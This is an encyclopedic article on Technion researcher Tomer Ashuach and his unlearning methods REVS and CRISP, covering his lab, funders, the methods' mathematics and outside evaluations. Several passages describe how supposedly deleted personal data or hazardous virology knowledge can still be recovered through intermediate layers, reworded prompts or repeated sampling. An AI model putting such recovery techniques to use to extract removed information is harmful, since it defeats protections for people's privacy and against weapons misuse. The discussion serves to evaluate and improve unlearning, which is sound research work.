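# Tomer Ashuach: research on language models at the Technion

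## Ashuach's studies, laboratory, internships and co-authors

Tomer Ashuach is a doctoral student at the Technion – Israel Institute of Technology in Haifa who studies how large language models store knowledge and how to remove some of it after training. Ashuach's adviser is Yonatan Belinkov, who leads a group there on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. Ashuach lists three interests on a personal website: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), knowledge and unlearning, and AI safety and alignment.

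The website also lists three papers, all with Ashuach as first author. In *REVS* (2024), Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov delete personal data that a model has memorised, such as email addresses, by editing single neurons. *CRISP* (2025), by Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, removes a model's knowledge of a whole subject area, such as hazardous virology, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal state into more readable parts. *Masked by Consensus* (2026), by Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, tests whether a model's internal state contains information, missing from other models' states, about whether the answer it is about to give is correct.

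### Chronology

The REVS preprint appeared in June 2024, when all three of its authors were at the Technion. That year Ashuach also interned at IBM Research in Israel, doing applied engineering rather than interpretability research. The project was a tool to extract data-related risks from legal documents and assess their urgency. It used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's input before it answers.

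REVS came out in 2025 in *Findings of the ACL*, a companion volume to the main proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting, one of the field's main conferences. Ashuach returned to IBM that year, under the heading "Actionable Interpretability in LLMs", to study how rewording a prompt affects a model's robustness across several benchmarks. The CRISP preprint followed in August 2025 and "Masked by Consensus" in April 2026. The ACL Anthology, the association's archive, lists both under his name as long papers in the main volume of the 2026 meeting.

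"Masked by Consensus" has five authors, three of whom work at IBM Research, so the paper may have come out of Ashuach's second internship. But he described the 2025 project as a study of paraphrased prompts, and the paper addresses a different question.

Ashuach's website lists no earlier degree. Technion's register of finished theses, *PhD and MSc Theses*, has eight master's theses under Belinkov's name, none of them Ashuach's. Ashuach also does not seem to have given interviews or written essays or policy statements.

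### Belinkov's laboratory

The Technion NLP Lab belongs to the computer science faculty. It works on interpretability, robustness, language tools for the humanities, Semitic languages (especially Hebrew and Arabic) and biological language models, which treat proteins or DNA as a kind of text. Its members teach courses including an introduction to NLP and one on transformers, the network design behind most current language models. Visiting speakers in 2024 and 2025 came from other Israeli universities and from Princeton, Brown, Northeastern and Amsterdam.

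On its *Joining* page, the Technion NLP Lab asks current Technion students to take the introductory course first, and recommends machine learning and deep learning as well. Students with some background can then take a seminar or do a supervised project. Applicants from outside the Technion who want a master's degree apply to the faculty and don't need an adviser beforehand. Those who already have a master's and want a doctorate write to Belinkov directly, and normally have some experience in the field. Belinkov took almost no new students in 2025–26, which he spent at Harvard.

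Belinkov's first degree, at Tel Aviv University, was in mathematics and Arabic studies. His older Technion homepage lists a master's thesis on the Arabic dialect of the town of Jisr az-Zarqa, which he wrote while working as a software engineer. He then moved to MIT, where James Glass supervised his doctorate on the internal representations of language in deep learning models, with applications to machine translation and speech recognition. He finished it in 2018 and then became a postdoc at Harvard. According to the Israel Young Academy, he is now an associate professor and has received the Wolf Foundation's Krill Prize.

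Belinkov's most relevant work to Ashuach's subject is probably *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, which he wrote in 2022 with Kevin Meng, David Bau and Alex Andonian. It helped establish the idea that particular layers of a model store facts and that changing the weights there can change a fact. A 2023 successor, MEMIT, edits many facts at once, and Ashuach later compared REVS with a modified version of it. One of Belinkov's Technion projects aimed to measure how concentrated or spread out information is within a model. This matters because editing a few neurons can remove a fact only if it is stored mostly in those neurons.

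Belinkov spent his year at Harvard at the Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence together. Lang's *Kempner Institute Welcomes Yonatan Belinkov and Daphna Weinshall as Visiting Scholars* (2025) quotes him as wanting to scale interpretability up "to more realistic use cases". In the abstract of a talk there, Harvard SEAS's *AI Interpretability*, he wrote that the field had so far "had little impact on shortcomings of these models". His main examples of how to do better were about removing undesired knowledge. In Technion's *Meet Prof. Yonatan Belinkov* (2026), he gives two such problems, deleting what ChatGPT holds about him and deleting instructions for building a bomb, which are roughly the problems that REVS and CRISP address.

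### Co-authors and funders

Belinkov is an author of all three papers. Martin Tutek co-wrote the two on unlearning, and moved from the Technion to the University of Zagreb between them. Dana Arad of the Technion and Aaron Mueller of Boston University joined for CRISP. Earlier in 2025, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in a paper that sparse autoencoders are good for steering a model if one selects the right features, and selecting features is also the first step of CRISP. The ACL Anthology's page for Yonatan Belinkov lists another joint work from that year, in which Arad, Mueller, Tutek, Belinkov and four others reported the results of a shared task, a kind of open competition, on locating the parts of a language model that carry out a given computation.

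"Masked by Consensus" has three authors from IBM, Shai Gretz, Yoav Katz and Liat Ein-Dor. Ein-Dor is listed last, a position that in this field usually goes to the senior author.

According to its acknowledgements, REVS received funding from Open Philanthropy (an "AI Alignment grant"), the Israel Science Foundation, the Azrieli Foundation (a fellowship for early-career faculty) and the European Research Council (ERC, through Belinkov's project Control-LM). CRISP received funding from the ERC, the Israel Science Foundation and Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy was later renamed, and Arad also had support from the Ariane de Rothschild Women Doctoral Program. "Masked by Consensus" received funding only from the ERC and the Israel Science Foundation.

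Open Philanthropy began supporting Belinkov before any of these papers came out. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) names him among the interpretability researchers in a funding round of $16,604,737. Technion's *Prestigious Grant Awarded to Prof. Yonatan Belinkov* (2023) describes a grant he won with David Bau of Northeastern University to develop interpretable methods of controlling AI. Belinkov said then that tracing the knowledge in language models should help with "emergent and unexpected behaviors". That aim is much wider than deleting email addresses, which probably explains why an alignment funder supported a privacy paper.

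The ERC money is a Starting Grant. According to Technion (2024), the ERC awarded 494 of these grants that year, worth €780 million in total, or about €1.6 million each on average, with a success rate of 11%. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, Control-LM aims to work out the internal mechanisms of language models so that people can control them more safely and efficiently.

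### Tokens, hidden states and neurons

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text "The capital of France is", the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The program running it then picks a token, most likely "Paris", adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

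Inside the model, each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers. In Llama-3-8B, a Meta model that Ashuach edits in REVS, the list has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from the hidden states of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's hidden state separately. Each part computes a new list of the same length and adds it to the old one. Researchers call the running total the residual stream.

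After the last layer, the "unembedding" matrix U converts the hidden state into scores for the vocabulary. Since every layer adds to the same hidden state, one can also apply U earlier, say after layer 20, and often get sensible scores. An analyst can use this to track how a likely answer rises in the ranking from layer to layer. An attacker can use it to look for a supposedly deleted email address. If the address still ranks high at layer 20, the deletion only took effect near the output.

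Ashuach's neuron editing takes place in the feed-forward part. Somewhat simplified, its output for an incoming hidden state x is

MLP(x) = FF₂ · σ(FF₁ · x)

where FF₁ and FF₂ are matrices of trained weights and σ is a function that shrinks negative values to zero or close to it. Write a for the intermediate list σ(FF₁ · x). Multiplying a by FF₂ amounts to taking each column of FF₂, scaling it by the matching entry of a, and adding up the results:

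MLP(x) = a₁n₁ + a₂n₂ + … + aₘnₘ

Ashuach uses "neuron" to mean one of the columns n, though other researchers often use the word for the entries of a. Each column is a fixed direction in the residual stream, and the matching entry of a is how strongly the current text activates it. Llama-3-8B has 14,336 of these neurons in every layer.

A neuron has the same length as a hidden state, so one can multiply it by U as well. The product ranks the vocabulary by how strongly the neuron promotes each token when it is active. Ashuach and colleagues adopt the view, from earlier work by Mor Geva and others, that feed-forward layers build predictions in this way, which lets them look for a stored email address neuron by neuron.

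Studying individual neurons is useful but gives an incomplete picture, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things and a piece of knowledge may be spread across many neurons. In CRISP, Ashuach and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders, whose features separate mixed concepts better than neurons do.

### Filtering, steering and changing weights

People want to remove knowledge from models for reasons of privacy, copyright and safety. Before training, developers can filter the data so that the model never sees, and so cannot memorise, certain documents. But filters miss things, and as Ashuach and colleagues point out in REVS, every later discovery of sensitive data means retraining the entire model. A related technique, differential privacy, limits how much any single training example can influence the model, but often makes the model worse.

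Steering happens while the model is running. Extra code changes the hidden states but not the weights, for instance by forcing a feature linked to viruses to a large negative value whenever it becomes active. This is quick to try and easy to undo. The main objection CRISP raises to steering is that the knowledge is still in the weights, so anyone who can download them can run the model without the extra code. The objection has less force where a company runs the model on its own servers and customers see only the answers.

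REVS and CRISP both change the model's weights, so anyone who downloads them gets the altered model. Machine unlearning is the usual name for changing a trained model so that it no longer holds or produces chosen information, without retraining it from scratch. Some methods train the model further, in many small steps that make the unwanted text less likely. In model editing, the researcher instead finds the small part of the weights that seems responsible and rewrites only that part.

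Either approach may also remove harmless knowledge. For example, a model that has lost dangerous knowledge of virology may also fail at school biology. Researchers therefore use a target set of text that represents the knowledge to be removed, and a retain set of similar but harmless text on which the model should behave as before.

It is also hard to tell whether an unlearning method has worked, because a model can stop producing information that it still holds. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which standard tests could suggest successful forgetting, while reworded questions and strategic prompts suggested otherwise.

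## REVS: removing memorised personal data by editing neurons

Language models sometimes repeat parts of their training data word for word, including email addresses and phone numbers. GPT-J-6B, one of the two models Ashuach edits in REVS, was trained on the Pile, a public text collection of about 800 GB that includes emails from the energy company Enron. In *Private Memorization Editing*, Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025) collected 3,333 email addresses from the Enron emails, along with thousands of phone numbers and URLs from the Pile's web pages, and measured how many GPT-J and two smaller models reproduced.

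Ruzzetti and colleagues distinguish memorisation from association. A model has memorised an address if it produces the address after the text that preceded it in training. It associates the address with a person if it can produce the address from a new prompt that mentions the person. Earlier studies recovered more addresses through memorisation, so Ruzzetti and colleagues argue for editing the memorised passage instead of trying to break the link between a name and an address. REVS also works on a particular prompt and the text that follows it.

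### ROME and MEMIT

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method in Belinkov's 2022 paper on factual associations, changes one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT spreads a batch of edits over several layers.

Both treat FF₂, the second matrix of the feed-forward part, as a lookup table. When the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", the list of activations a acts as a key, and the vector that FF₂ returns for it is the value. To move the tower to Rome, one finds a value that makes the model answer "Rome" and changes the matrix so that the old key returns the new value. Ruzzetti and colleagues give MEMIT's update as

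Δ = (V\* − WK\*) K\*ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K\*K\*ᵀ)⁻¹

where W is the current matrix, K\* holds the keys to change, V\* the new values and K₀ the keys of other text. The first bracket is the gap between the values one wants and the values the matrix returns now. The last bracket keeps the update small in directions that other text uses heavily.

This works less well for deletion because an email address has no obvious replacement, unlike a fact in which one city can be swapped for another. Ruzzetti and colleagues substitute a dummy address such as mail@domain.com. For their comparison, Ashuach and colleagues instead modified MEMIT to lower the probability of the unwanted tokens.

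MEMIT can also damage much of a model's other knowledge when it is used to delete facts. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) describes a test on 20 facts in Llama2-7B that scored the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. After MEMIT, the overlap was 0.017 on the facts to forget, but only 0.207 on the facts to keep. A method that trains the model further scored 0.604 on the facts to keep, but was less effective at removing the facts to forget (0.167). With larger batches, MEMIT's score on the facts to keep fell below 0.01.

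### How REVS works

REVS stands for "rank editing in the vocabulary space". It needs no replacement text and no further training. Given a prompt and the sensitive sequence that follows, it goes through these steps:

1. Choose the two rarest tokens in the sequence. Anyone trying to recover an email address needs all of its tokens, so hiding one or two should be enough. Rare tokens also matter less to other text: a fragment of an unusual surname is a better target than ".com".
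2. Run the model on the prompt and find the layers where the target token ranks high when one applies the unembedding matrix U to the hidden state.
3. In each of those layers, take the neurons that are most active on this prompt, and among them pick those that promote the target token most. Editing an inactive neuron would do nothing for this prompt, and editing an active but unrelated one would only cause damage.
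4. Multiply each chosen neuron by U to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Replace the target token's score with a low number, then convert the list of scores back into a neuron with the pseudoinverse of U.
5. Check where the token now ranks in the neuron's scores, and try again with a different number if the rank is wrong. Edit more neurons until the token also ranks low enough in the hidden state, then go to the next layer.

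*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) lists the REVS settings for GPT-J. REVS chooses from the 100 most active neurons in a layer, starting with five and editing at most 30. It first sets a target score of −10 for the token. If the token still ranks too high, it multiplies the target by 1.3, and if the token has dropped too far, it multiplies the target by 0.8. It accepts the edited neuron once the token ranks between 30,000th and 45,000th in a vocabulary of about 50,000.

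Setting the whole neuron to zero would be simpler, but would also remove everything else that the neuron contributes.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and hidden states of two numbers. If the rows of U, one per token, are (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), and the neuron is (2,1), then multiplying U by the neuron gives the scores (2, 1, 3). The neuron therefore promotes token 3 most.

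Suppose token 3 is the one to hide. REVS leaves the other two scores alone and asks for −1.5 in third position, which makes the list (2, 1, −1.5). The pseudoinverse of U is

U⁺ = ⅓ × [ 2 −1 1 ; −1 2 1 ]

and multiplying it by the list gives a new neuron, (0.5, −0.5). Its scores are (0.5, −0.5, 0). Token 3 has dropped only to second place, and its score is 0, not the −1.5 that REVS asked for.

This happens because a neuron of two numbers can't produce every combination of three scores. Here the third score always equals the sum of the first two, so no neuron has the scores (2, 1, −1.5). The pseudoinverse returns the neuron whose scores have the smallest sum of squared errors. It spreads the error over all three tokens, so tokens 1 and 2 each lose 1.5 points even though the target left their scores unchanged. Real models have the same problem on a larger scale. Llama-3-8B has about 128,000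 tokens in its vocabulary but only 4,096 numbers in each neuron.

Hakimi and colleagues derive how much of a requested change takes effect. If u is the target token's row of U, written as a column, the fraction is

c = uᵀ (UᵀU)⁻¹ u

which is always between 0 and 1. For token 3 it is ⅔. REVS asked for a drop of 4.5 points, from 3 to −1.5, and got a drop of 3. Asking for −6 means a drop of 9, of which 6 takes effect. The neuron becomes (−1, −2), the scores become (−1, −2, −3), and token 3 is last.

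The fraction differs from token to token, so no single request suits all of them. This is why REVS checks the rank after each attempt. (The example leaves out one complication, the model's final normalisation step, which REVS applies when it converts a neuron to scores and reverses on the way back.)

### Datasets and measurements

Ashuach and colleagues tested REVS on Llama-3-8B and GPT-J-6B, using email addresses, URLs and social security numbers. The models had memorised the email addresses and URLs during their original training. The social security numbers were synthetic, and the researchers trained the models to memorise them. They compared REVS with six other methods, including constrained fine-tuning, a modified version of MEMIT, and RMU, which disrupts the model's hidden states on the target text. They repeated the tests on six different splits of the data into sequences to delete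 and sequences to keep.

The main result is an "unlearning score", which combines up to three measurements:

- Efficacy: how far the target tokens have fallen in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. It reaches 100% when they leave the top 100.
- Specificity: the share of the other memorised sequences that the model can still produce. It is 100% before editing.
- Generality, for the social security numbers only: whether the deletion also holds for prompts that REVS did not use.

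The score is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lowest of the numbers. A method therefore can't score well by deleting everything.

A separate extraction resistance score measures whether traces of the target remain. It covers the token's rank in intermediate layers, changes in that rank between layers, and whether the target reappears when the prompt is changed slightly.

### Results on Llama-3-8B

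REVS had the best unlearning score on all three kinds of data:

| Data | REVS | Next best method |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic social security numbers | 89.6 | 37.0 |
| Email addresses | 62.4 | 50.3 |
| URLs | 44.3 | 28.0 |

REVS has its largest lead on the social security numbers, which are the least realistic test data. Researchers planted them shortly before deleting them, whereas a company that receives a deletion request has to remove something its model learned in its original training. On the paper's project page, Ashuach and colleagues suggest that such information may be "more deeply ingrained" in the weights. The email and URL results, where REVS leads by 12 and 16 points respectively, are probably a better guide to practical use.

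Specificity on URLs was only 30.9%, so the edited model lost more than two-thirds of the URLs it was supposed to keep. Together with the score of 44.3, this implies an efficacy of around 78%, so REVS did not fully hide the targets either. Shared tokens may partly explain the low specificity, since an edited neuron demotes its token in every text that activates it.

REVS also reduced general ability somewhat, with accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, falling from 47.8% to 44.2%. For email addresses memorised by Llama, REVS came second in extraction resistance.

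### From the 2024 preprint to the 2025 paper

The preprint's results, which Ashuach and colleagues still show on the project page, are narrower, covering only GPT-J, email addresses and social security numbers, and two competing methods. The modified MEMIT came close to REVS on social security numbers, scoring 78.1 against 81.5, and preserved more of the other numbers, with a specificity of 84% against 70%. REVS had a clearer lead on email addresses, 80.7 to 70.1.

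One of the preprint's extraction tests, based on rank changes between layers, is also fairly uninformative. The unedited GPT-J, which still produced every address, scored 83.8 out of 100 on it, and REVS raised this only to 87.1. The test of intermediate layers distinguishes the edited model from the unedited one much better, with scores of 0 before editing and 81 after.

By December 2024 Ashuach and colleagues had rewritten the abstract and called REVS a "non-gradient-based" method. The version they published in July 2025 added Llama-3-8B, the URLs and four more competing methods, so much broader evidence supports the claim that REVS outperforms the alternatives.

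Ashuach and colleagues leave open whether REVS can handle much larger amounts of information and other kinds of naturally memorised data. They also say it needs testing against finer-grained extraction methods. Because of its design, REVS can only delete a sequence if somebody has already found both the sequence and a prompt that produces it.

### Tests by other researchers

The first outside test of REVS was a student project. Ragata (2024), in *Unlearning Personally Identifiable Information from OLMo*, applied it to OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Efficacy was 99.95% on social security numbers, 96.9% on email addresses and 99.9% on phone numbers, and specificity was 71 to 72% on all three. The model's predictions of ordinary text got only slightly worse. This is mild evidence that REVS works on another model family, but Ragata did not compare it with other methods.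 Ragata also describes the generalisation score as high but gives no figure.

Hakimi and colleagues, at LMU Munich and the University of Copenhagen, ran a much larger test. Their own method, Output Vector Editing (OVE), changes neurons through the same kind of projection, but calculates each change in one go instead of searching for the right rank. The main variant, OVE-MA, picks the positions in the text where an edit should have most effect, and makes at most 5 or 20 changes to neurons per text. They collected passages that a model reproduces from a given opening, edited the model, and then generated 21 continuations for each. If any of these was close to the original 20 tokens, they counted the passage as recoverable. The table gives the percentage still recoverable after editing, so lower is better:

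| Model | REVS | OVE-MA, up to 5 changes | OVE-MA, up to 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 32.0 | 24.5 | 2.1 |
| OLMo-1B | 36.1 | 90.2 | 84.4 |
| SmolLM-360M | 14.0 | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| Llama2-7B | 14.0 | 57.7 | 18.0 |

REVS did better on three of the four models, although the test did not favour it. Hakimi and colleagues developed OVE on OLMo-7B, using some of the same passages as in the evaluation, and did not tune REVS for each model. They also used REVS to edit one token per passage, whereas the original method edits the two rarest.

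The share of passages found after REVS depends heavily on how many of the model's continuations are checked. On OLMo-7B, checking only the most likely continuation finds 12.6% of the passages, which looks slightly better than the 14.5% for OVE-MA with five changes. Checking 21 continuations raises the REVS figure to 32.0%. On a subset of 100 passages, going from 21 to 76 continuations raised it from 28% to 42%, the largest increase of any method. REVS evidently makes many passages unlikely, but the model can still produce them.

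Side effects varied even more. On OLMo-7B, a single REVS edit barely changed the benchmark results. On Llama2-7B, a single edit lowered accuracy on factual questions by 8.8 percentage points on average and multiplied perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by about 2.4. Part of the problem was using settings for GPT-J, which specify ranks up to 45,000, on Llama2, which has only 32,000 tokens. But with thresholds adapted to the smaller vocabulary, accuracy on factual questions still fell by 7.2 points. Anyone using REVS on a new model will probably need to tune it and check the model's other abilities afterwards.

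Hakimi and colleagues also made 100 consecutive edits to OLMo-7B without restoring the weights. With REVS, perplexity rose only from 16.6 to 18.7 and benchmark accuracy fell by about one point, while 26% of the passages remained recoverable. OVE-MA with five changes left only 3.7% recoverable, but raised perplexity by 53 points on average. These results give some evidence of how the methods scale, though the operator of a large model might need many more than 100 deletions.

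It is unclear whether REVS changes the weights that store an address or only those that help to output it. On OLMo-7B, it made 376 changes per passage, affecting at most about 0.1% of the model's neurons. But it selected those neurons because they were active and promoted the target token, which doesn't show that they stored the information.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the details of invented people, controlling which weights stored them. They split the people into six groups and let each group's data change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, so they could check whether an unlearning method edits the right ones. Leading methods hid the information well in the output, but were "highly imprecise" about where they edited, and the information could resurface. A simple training-based method,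 when given the correct locations, erased the information and resisted recovery better than the leading methods did.

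## CRISP: removing a subject area with sparse autoencoder features

REVS hides particular tokens after a particular prompt. That works for an email address, but nobody can list every sentence in which a model might explain how to make a virus more transmissible. CRISP (Concept Removal via Interpretable Sparse Projections) instead starts from a collection of texts about a subject. It finds features that are much more active on these texts than on harmless ones, then trains the model to suppress them.

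### Why features instead of neurons

Ashuach and colleagues say they use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in CRISP because SAEs allow more precise edits than neurons do. They never describe their work as a move from REVS to CRISP, so any other reasons for the change are guesswork.

Three of CRISP's five authors, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, had also just studied how to choose SAE features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes input features, which respond to certain words in the text the model reads, from output features, which make the model write certain words. Turning up an input feature for "primary" only made Gemma repeat the word "school", while turning up an output feature for hair produced a sensible sentence about a girl's hair. Few features do both. Steering improved two- to threefold when the researchers kept only features with a clear effect on the output.

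*Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) had already tested SAEs for unlearning on two small Gemma models. Whenever a biology-related feature became active, the researchers set it to a fixed negative value. Setting it to zero did not work. On one question about antibiotic resistance in bats, the model still gave the right answer with over 99% probability when the feature was set to zero, and it settled on a wrong answer only when the value reached about −18. Using 10 to 20 features at once removed much of the hazardous biology knowledge, but accuracy on unrelated questions fell more than with RMU, one of the rival methods in the REVS tests.

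Farrell and colleagues changed the model only while it was running, and suggested that later work might edit the weights directly. Ashuach and colleagues cite that study as an example of the run-time approach that CRISP is meant to improve on, so the wish to edit the weights instead is probably the clearest motive for their work.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns a hidden state h into a much longer list of feature activations, and the decoder tries to rebuild the hidden state from that list:

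a(h) = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec a(h) + b_dec

The matrices W and vectors b are learned, and σ sets most activations to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction in the residual stream. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activation and adds up the results, much as a feed-forward layer does with its neurons' output vectors.

Training minimises

L = ‖ĥ − h‖² + λ‖a(h)‖₁

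The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all the activations times a constant λ. Every active feature increases this second term, so the SAE learns to use only a few at a time. The SAEs that Arad and colleagues used on Gemma-2-2B have about 16,000 features in each layer, while the hidden state has 2,304 numbers.

An SAE learns its features without labels. Researchers infer what a feature means from the texts that activate it or the tokens it promotes, and the website Neuronpedia publishes descriptions of many features. CRISP uses existing SAEs, Llama Scope for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma Scope for Gemma-2-2B. Applying it to another model requires good SAEs trained for that model.

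### Selecting the features

CRISP runs the model on the target set and the retain set and records every feature's activation on every token. For each feature it then computes two numbers:

- Count difference: the number of target tokens on which the feature is active, minus the number of retain tokens on which it is active.
- Activation ratio: the feature's total activation on the target set, divided by its total activation on the retain set.

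In each layer, CRISP takes the k features with the largest count difference, where k is between 5 and 50, and drops any with a ratio below 3. Here is how that works for two invented features:

| | A: viral envelopes | B: disease in general |
|---|---|---|
| Active target tokens | 4,000 | 30,000 |
| Active retain tokens | 500 | 24,000 |
| Count difference | 3,500 | 6,000 |
| Total activation, target set | 20,000 | 60,000 |
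| Total activation, retain set | 1,000 | 48,000 |
| Activation ratio | 20 | 1.25 |

B has the larger count difference because it is active so often. The ratio filter removes it from the candidates, since suppressing B would damage ordinary medical knowledge. The ratio alone would not be enough either, because a feature active on three target tokens and no retain tokens would have an enormous ratio but hardly matter.

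This procedure selects features by the text that activates them, which Arad and colleagues had found to be a poor guide for steering. On Gemma, the best settings also use features from layers 4 to 14 of 26, mostly in the half of the model where input features dominate. That may be fine for unlearning, which might work by stopping the model from recognising the subject, whereas steering has to make the model write about something.

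### Training the model

CRISP changes the model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small correction to each. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, so it has few trainable numbers, and one can add it permanently to the original matrix afterwards. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

- Unlearning loss: the average activation of the selected features on the target set, plus a constant times the average activation of all features there.
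- Retention loss: the squared distance between the hidden states of the edited and the original model on the retain set.
- Coherence loss: the same distance in the final layer, on 20 short harmless explanations from the same field, which Claude Sonnet 4 wrote.

The weights are 0.01, 0.99 and 0.01. They don't show how much each aim matters, because the losses are on different scales.

The corrections go into layers 3 to 9, although the features they suppress can be as late as layer 28. During training, the SAE only measures activations, and the finished model runs without it. The second part of the unlearning loss suppresses every feature that is active on the target texts, selected or not, which fits poorly with the claim that CRISP targets only specific features.

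*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025), published three months before the CRISP preprint, presents PISCES, the method most similar to CRISP. PISCES resembles REVS but uses SAE features instead of vocabulary scores. It passes a neuron through the encoder, sets the features for the unwanted concept to negative values, and uses the decoder to turn the result back into a neuron. It needs no training, but a person has to check the list of features. CRISP selects features automatically, and it can learn to suppress a feature in hazardous text without suppressing it in harmless text. Ashuach and colleagues discuss PISCES but did not include it in their experiments.

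### Tests on biology and cybersecurity

The main tests use WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks. Guessing gives a score of 25%. For biology, the target set consists of abstracts on expert-level virology and the retain set of abstracts on general biology. For cybersecurity, both sets come from GitHub searches, using phrases such as "firewall bypass" for the target set and "data structures" for the retain set. School and college questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge benchmark, measure what the model retains in the same field.

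Ashuach and colleagues compared CRISP with two other training methods. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) pushes the hidden states on target text towards a random direction. ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) trains the model to respond to the target subject as it would to a harmless alternative. They tried 200 settings of each method, chose the best using half of the questions, and reported results on the other half. They also had Claude rate the models' continuations of 100 harmless prompts from 0 to 2 for fluency and, separately, for staying on topic.

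These are the results for Llama on biology:

| | Untouched | ELM | RMU | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (%, lower is better) | 68.3 | 41.4 | 34.5 | 30.9 |
| Retained biology (%) | 76.8 | 62.2 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| All of MMLU (%) | 61.2 | 55.3 | 59.5 | 60.3 |
| Fluency (0–2) | 1.24 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| On the subject (0–2) | 1.77 | 1.24 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Overall | 56.6 | 33.9 | 52.5 | 60.1 |

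CRISP lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions to near the level of guessing, while accuracy on the biology it was meant to retain fell by less than three points. This was a better balance than either RMU or ELM achieved. Its weakness is fluency, which fell by more than a third. Still, when given the opening "Viral replication requires host cells", the CRISP model continued with a sensible sentence about viral proteins, while RMU produced incoherent text and ELM produced a refusal to discuss the topic.

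The overall score is the harmonic mean of the five measurements, after subtracting the hazardous score from 100 and converting the two ratings to percentages. For CRISP this gives

5 / (1/69.07 + 1/74.13 + 1/60.28 + 1/38.5 + 1/79) = 60.1

CRISP's total would have been about 68 if it had kept the original model's fluency. The unmodified model scores 56.6 without forgetting anything, because four of the five measurements reward leaving the model unchanged. CRISP's total is only 3.5 points higher, and the separate measurements are stronger evidence for CRISP than the total is.

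The overall scores in the other settings are more mixed:

| | Untouched | ELM | RMU | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Gemma | 54.4 | 22.1 | 51.9 | 56.7 |
| Cybersecurity, Llama | 61.3 | 58.9 | 52.5 | 61.7 |
| Cybersecurity, Gemma | 52.6 | 43.3 | 44.8 | 49.0 |
| Harry Potter, Llama | 47.9 | 34.8 | 58.0 | 53.8 |
| Harry Potter, Gemma | 44.3 | 17.2 | 41.6 | 49.3 |

CRISP does worse than the untouched Gemma on the cybersecurity questions. The untouched model answered only 33.9% of them correctly, so there was little knowledge to remove, and the loss of fluency outweighed the gain. On the Harry Potter questions with Llama, RMU does better than CRISP because its model wrote more fluently, although CRISP removed slightly more of the knowledge.

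Ashuach and colleagues say CRISP scores 5 to 34 points better than earlier methods on WMDP, but that range fits only the biology results. In cybersecurity, CRISP leads the better of the two earlier methods, RMU and ELM, by 2.8 points on Llama and 4.2 on Gemma. The researchers also chose each method's settings without considering fluency, so all three methods may have had more fluent settings that they didn't choose.

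### What the selected features respond to

Ashuach and colleagues looked up the selected biology features on Neuronpedia. The descriptions for layer 24 of Llama are roughly as expected, such as viral infections in mammals and the spread of infectious disease. Two descriptions for layer 14 of Gemma are odd. Feature 4008 is described as responding to flowers and their seasonal behaviour, and feature 11127 to financial crises. But feature 4008 is also active on texts about the replication of viral genomes, and feature 11127 on texts about poisonings, terrorist attacks and missile alerts.

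They suggest that either these features mix several concepts or Neuronpedia's descriptions are incomplete. Incomplete descriptions would be harmless. But if the features do mix concepts, SAE features share some of the same problem as neurons, and suppressing 11127 could affect what the model writes about banking. The retention loss would do little to prevent this, since the retain set is about biology. Three more of the top ten Gemma features have descriptions unrelated to disease: economic inequality, ongoing commitments, and technical codes.

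Even the well-behaved features concern vaccines, infections and pandemics in general, not the dangerous parts of virology. A model might therefore lose harmless knowledge close to the target while still passing a school biology test. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, raise this objection to CRISP by name. They used GPT-5.2 to write 100 safe but expert-level biology questions. After RMU, Zephyr-7B lost only 3 points on school and college biology but fell from 98% to 47% on the expert questions. They did not run CRISP. No human expert checked the biology questions, but a few bad ones are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

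In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) tested CRISP's effect on neighbouring knowledge by erasing 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter and the Second World War, and then asking about similar topics, such as other fantasy novels. Llama's accuracy on the similar topics fell from 92.4% to 76.6% with multiple-choice questions, and from 79.3% to 43.4% when it had to write the answer itself. These results are much worse than those on WMDP, perhaps partly because the retain set was a random sample of Wikipedia, whereas CRISP's own experiments used harmless text from the same field.

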